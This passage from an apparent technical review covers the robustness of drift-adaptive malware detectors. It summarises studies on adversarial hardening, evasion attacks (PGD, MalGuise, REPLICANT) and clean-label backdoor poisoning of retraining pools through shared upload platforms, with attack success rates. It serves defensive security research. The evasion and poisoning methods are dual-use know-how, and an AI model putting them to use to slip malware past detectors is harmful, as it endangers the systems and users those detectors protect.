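|---|---|---|---|
| No updates or hardening | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The F1 column is A-AUT multiplied by 100. The attack success rates are averaged over time in the same way and computed only on malware. The white-box attacker can see the detector's scores, while the black-box attacker sees only its labels.

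Active learning alone nearly doubled F1 but hardly affected evasion. Hardening alone stopped almost all the attacks but did little about drift. Applying ordinary active learning to a hardened detector recovered most of the lost accuracy, but about a fifth of the attacks then succeeded.

Uncertainty sampling may be part of the reason, because the apps it selects lie near the decision boundary, which an altered sample has to cross to evade detection. The altered samples used in the original hardening were based on malware from 2021 or 2022, so they may not have covered the features of later families. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

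Robust active learning kept 97% of the F1 improvement that ordinary active learning gave over the static detector, and the 0.8-point difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. White-box attacks succeeded slightly but significantly more often against robust active learning than against the detector hardened once, though both rates were below 1%.

These low rates apply to attackers that McFadden and colleagues trained only once, in the detector's original training period. In a separate test over two years, white-box attackers averaged a 9.9% success rate against hardened detectors. That test seems to have used attackers trained on the hardened models, so 9.9% is probably a better estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve. There is no equivalent figure for robust active learning.

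New kinds of alteration are a bigger problem. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the available code additions. Attackers succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half and 91.3% of the time with the full set. The table leaves out this risk because its attackers had only additions that were used in the hardening. A team would have to update its own attack methods as well as its apps.

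The attack used for hardening also matters. When McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors with an older attack that always picks the most effective next change, REPLICANT still evaded them 62.4% of the time. Hardening with REPLICANT lowered the older attack's success rate to 16.3% on average, which they attribute to the greater variety of altered samples. However, the older attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time against HCC, the neural network that trains on family labels.

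Hardening lowered average F1 in the first test month from 80.4% to 74.8%. A random forest lost only 1.5 points, while a linear detector designed to resist evasion lost 17.9. Over the whole test period, hardened detectors had a slightly higher average F1 than unhardened ones, perhaps because altered malware resembles some later variants. But even the best combination had an F1 of only about 50% over time, so attackers may often evade detection without altering their malware.

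### Altering old and recent Windows malware

A team that combines old and recent data also has to decide which to alter. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests this choice on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adapts to drift using a few new labels.

AdvDA has one network, $g$, that turns a file into features, and another, $f$, that classifies those features. A third network tries to tell old files from recent ones using the features. The training objective penalises $g$ when the third network succeeds, which favours features that look similar in both periods. If $S$ is the older data and $T$ the recent data, the version with adversarial training minimises

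$$L\big(f(g(\tilde S)),y_S\big)+\lambda_1L\big(f(g(\tilde T)),y_T\big)+\lambda_2\,\Omega(\tilde S,\tilde T)$$

The tildes mark data that may be altered, and $\Omega$ measures how well the third network separates the two periods. Li and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.02. Leaving both datasets unaltered gives the original AdvDA.

The older malware always came from March to May 2024. For each month from July to November, the team combined this data with 500 random labelled files from that month, trained a model and tested it on the next month, giving five test windows. The team did not carry the 500 files over to later months, so the schedule is neither an expanding window nor a window of only recent data. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families were absent from the previous month's data, so the malware was changing quickly. The benign files had no dates,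 and the team treated them as stable.

Li and colleagues used two attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and MalGuise. In PGD, an attacker with full access to the model repeats small gradient steps within a fixed limit. AdvDA reads each file as an image, and PGD changes the pixel values directly, so the result may not be a working program. MalGuise changes the program itself while preserving what it does, using only the detector's score.

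Without adversarial training, AdvDA caught 70.3% of unaltered malware. PGD evaded it every time, and MalGuise evaded it 12.9% of the time. The table shows the results after training on altered files. Each model faced the same attack, at the same strength, that it had trained on. All figures are averages over three thresholds, set for false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Attack used in training | Data altered | Attack success | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
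|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, small changes | Recent only | 28.6% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD, small changes | Old and recent | 3.2% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, larger changes | Recent only | 79.5% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| PGD, larger changes | Old and recent | 12.1% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise | Recent only | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise | Old and recent | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Altering the old data made a large difference against PGD and lowered ordinary detection by less than two points. Against MalGuise, it lowered attack success by only 1.9 points, while the share of unaltered malware caught fell by 39 points. Li and colleagues describe this loss as 32–44%, a range that covers the three thresholds, but those figures are percentage points. The detector caught less than half as much unaltered malware as before.

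They attribute the difference to how specific the alterations are. PGD makes small changes across the whole image, and similar changes work on old and new files, so resistance learned from old malware carries over to new malware. MalGuise tailors its changes to each program, so altered versions of old programs reveal little about how an attacker would alter new ones.

The loss of ordinary detection probably has more to do with what the altered files replaced. For MalGuise, the team replaced the original malware with altered versions instead of adding the altered versions to the training set. When they replaced only the recent malware, the original old malware was still in the training set, and detection stayed at 70.0%. When they replaced the old malware too, the model had no unaltered malware to learn from.

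The training set may also have shrunk, because only alterations that evaded AdvDA were used and MalGuise usually failed to evade it. Training took slightly less time after the old malware was replaced, which fits this explanation. The experiment is good evidence that unaltered old malware supports ordinary detection, even when the newest families are different. It is weaker evidence against altering old data, because the team didn't test keeping both versions. McFadden and colleagues did add altered samples to the originals, and their hardened detectors lost much less accuracy.

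The small gain against MalGuise is also uncertain. Attack success varied by about three points between test windows, and the smallest test set had only 54 malware samples. Altering the old files took 17.66 of the 18.40 hours, so Li and colleagues recommend altering only the recent data for this attack.

Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other. PGD still evaded every MalGuise-trained model, and MalGuise evaded the PGD-trained models between 10% and 15% of the time, about as often as it evaded the original AdvDA. Stronger versions of the same attack could also evade a model. After one model was trained on small PGD changes to old and recent data, larger PGD changes evaded it 75.9% of the time.

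The design of the detector may matter as much as adversarial training. MalGuise evaded MalConv, a network that reads a file's raw bytes, over 90% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It evaded AdvDA much less often, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to AdvDA's image-based network being less sensitive to small local changes. The two detectors differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much drift adaptation contributed.

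### Poisoned samples in the retraining pool

Regular retraining gives attackers a chance to influence the training data. Security teams often collect new samples from shared platforms where anyone can upload files. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker uploads harmless programs that contain a particular pattern. Analysts label them benign, and the retrained model learns to associate the pattern with benign software. Malware with the same pattern may then evade detection. Checking the labels doesn't prevent this, because they are all correct.

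*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests the attack on a neural network that a team retrains using the samples a drift detector ranks as most unusual. The tests use Windows programs from the Bodmas dataset and Android apps from AndroZoo. The paper assumes that the attacker knows 10% of the original training data, and it averages the results over 30 runs.

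Malware with the pattern added can evade a detector even without poisoning, so the effect of poisoning is the difference between the last two columns below. The team added 1,000 poisoned samples to the Windows training set and 4,000 to the Android one, roughly 3% and 5% of the totals after balancing the classes. The attacker designed the pattern using a similar neural network.

| Data and limit on the pattern | Success without poisoning | Success with poisoning |
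|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.25 of a feature's range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, 0.5 of a feature's range | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows, full range | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 100.0% |

Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. With large changes, the pattern worked almost every time even without poisoning. On Windows, with the full range of changes, the attack succeeded every time whether the attacker poisoned 100 samples or none. When the attacker designed the pattern using a small autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it), success on Windows with the full range fell from 95.6% to 91.3% after poisoning.

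Poisoning was also less predictable when malware had to get past both the classifier and the drift detector, and adding more poisoned samples sometimes lowered the attacker's overall success. In this test, analysts inspected the 200 or 500 most unusual samples and blocked any malware among them. Yang and colleagues explain that a drift detector built on an autoencoder has to reconstruct all the poisoned samples accurately but has limited room for them near the centre of the benign class. The detector therefore learns to place samples with the pattern farther out, where they look unusual.

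Their distance measurements partly support this. For a small autoencoder on the Windows data, the average distance from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 in one setting as poisoned samples increased from 100 to 1,000. For a larger autoencoder on the same data, the distances ended slightly lower, so a team can't rely on its drift detector to catch the attack.

The experiment makes poisoning easier than normal because every sample added during retraining came from the attacker, whereas real updates would include many ordinary new files. It also measured success on malware from the original training period, though Yang and colleagues report similar results on later malware.

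Choosing unusual samples for retraining creates another problem because new malware and deliberately altered files can both look unusual. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) found that methods designed to detect only drift or only adversarial samples were inadequate for the other kind. They propose adding different amounts of noise to each input and observing how the model's output changes. Early results on network traffic and Android malware were promising.

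The training window determines how long a poisoned sample can have an effect. An expanding window includes the sample in every later model, although its share of the data shrinks as the pool grows. A window of only recent data eventually drops the sample, but until then it makes up a larger share of the training set. Yang and colleagues tested only one round of retraining, so their results don't show which window would limit the damage better. A team using an expanding window could at least record each sample's source, then remove all data from any suspicious source and retrain.
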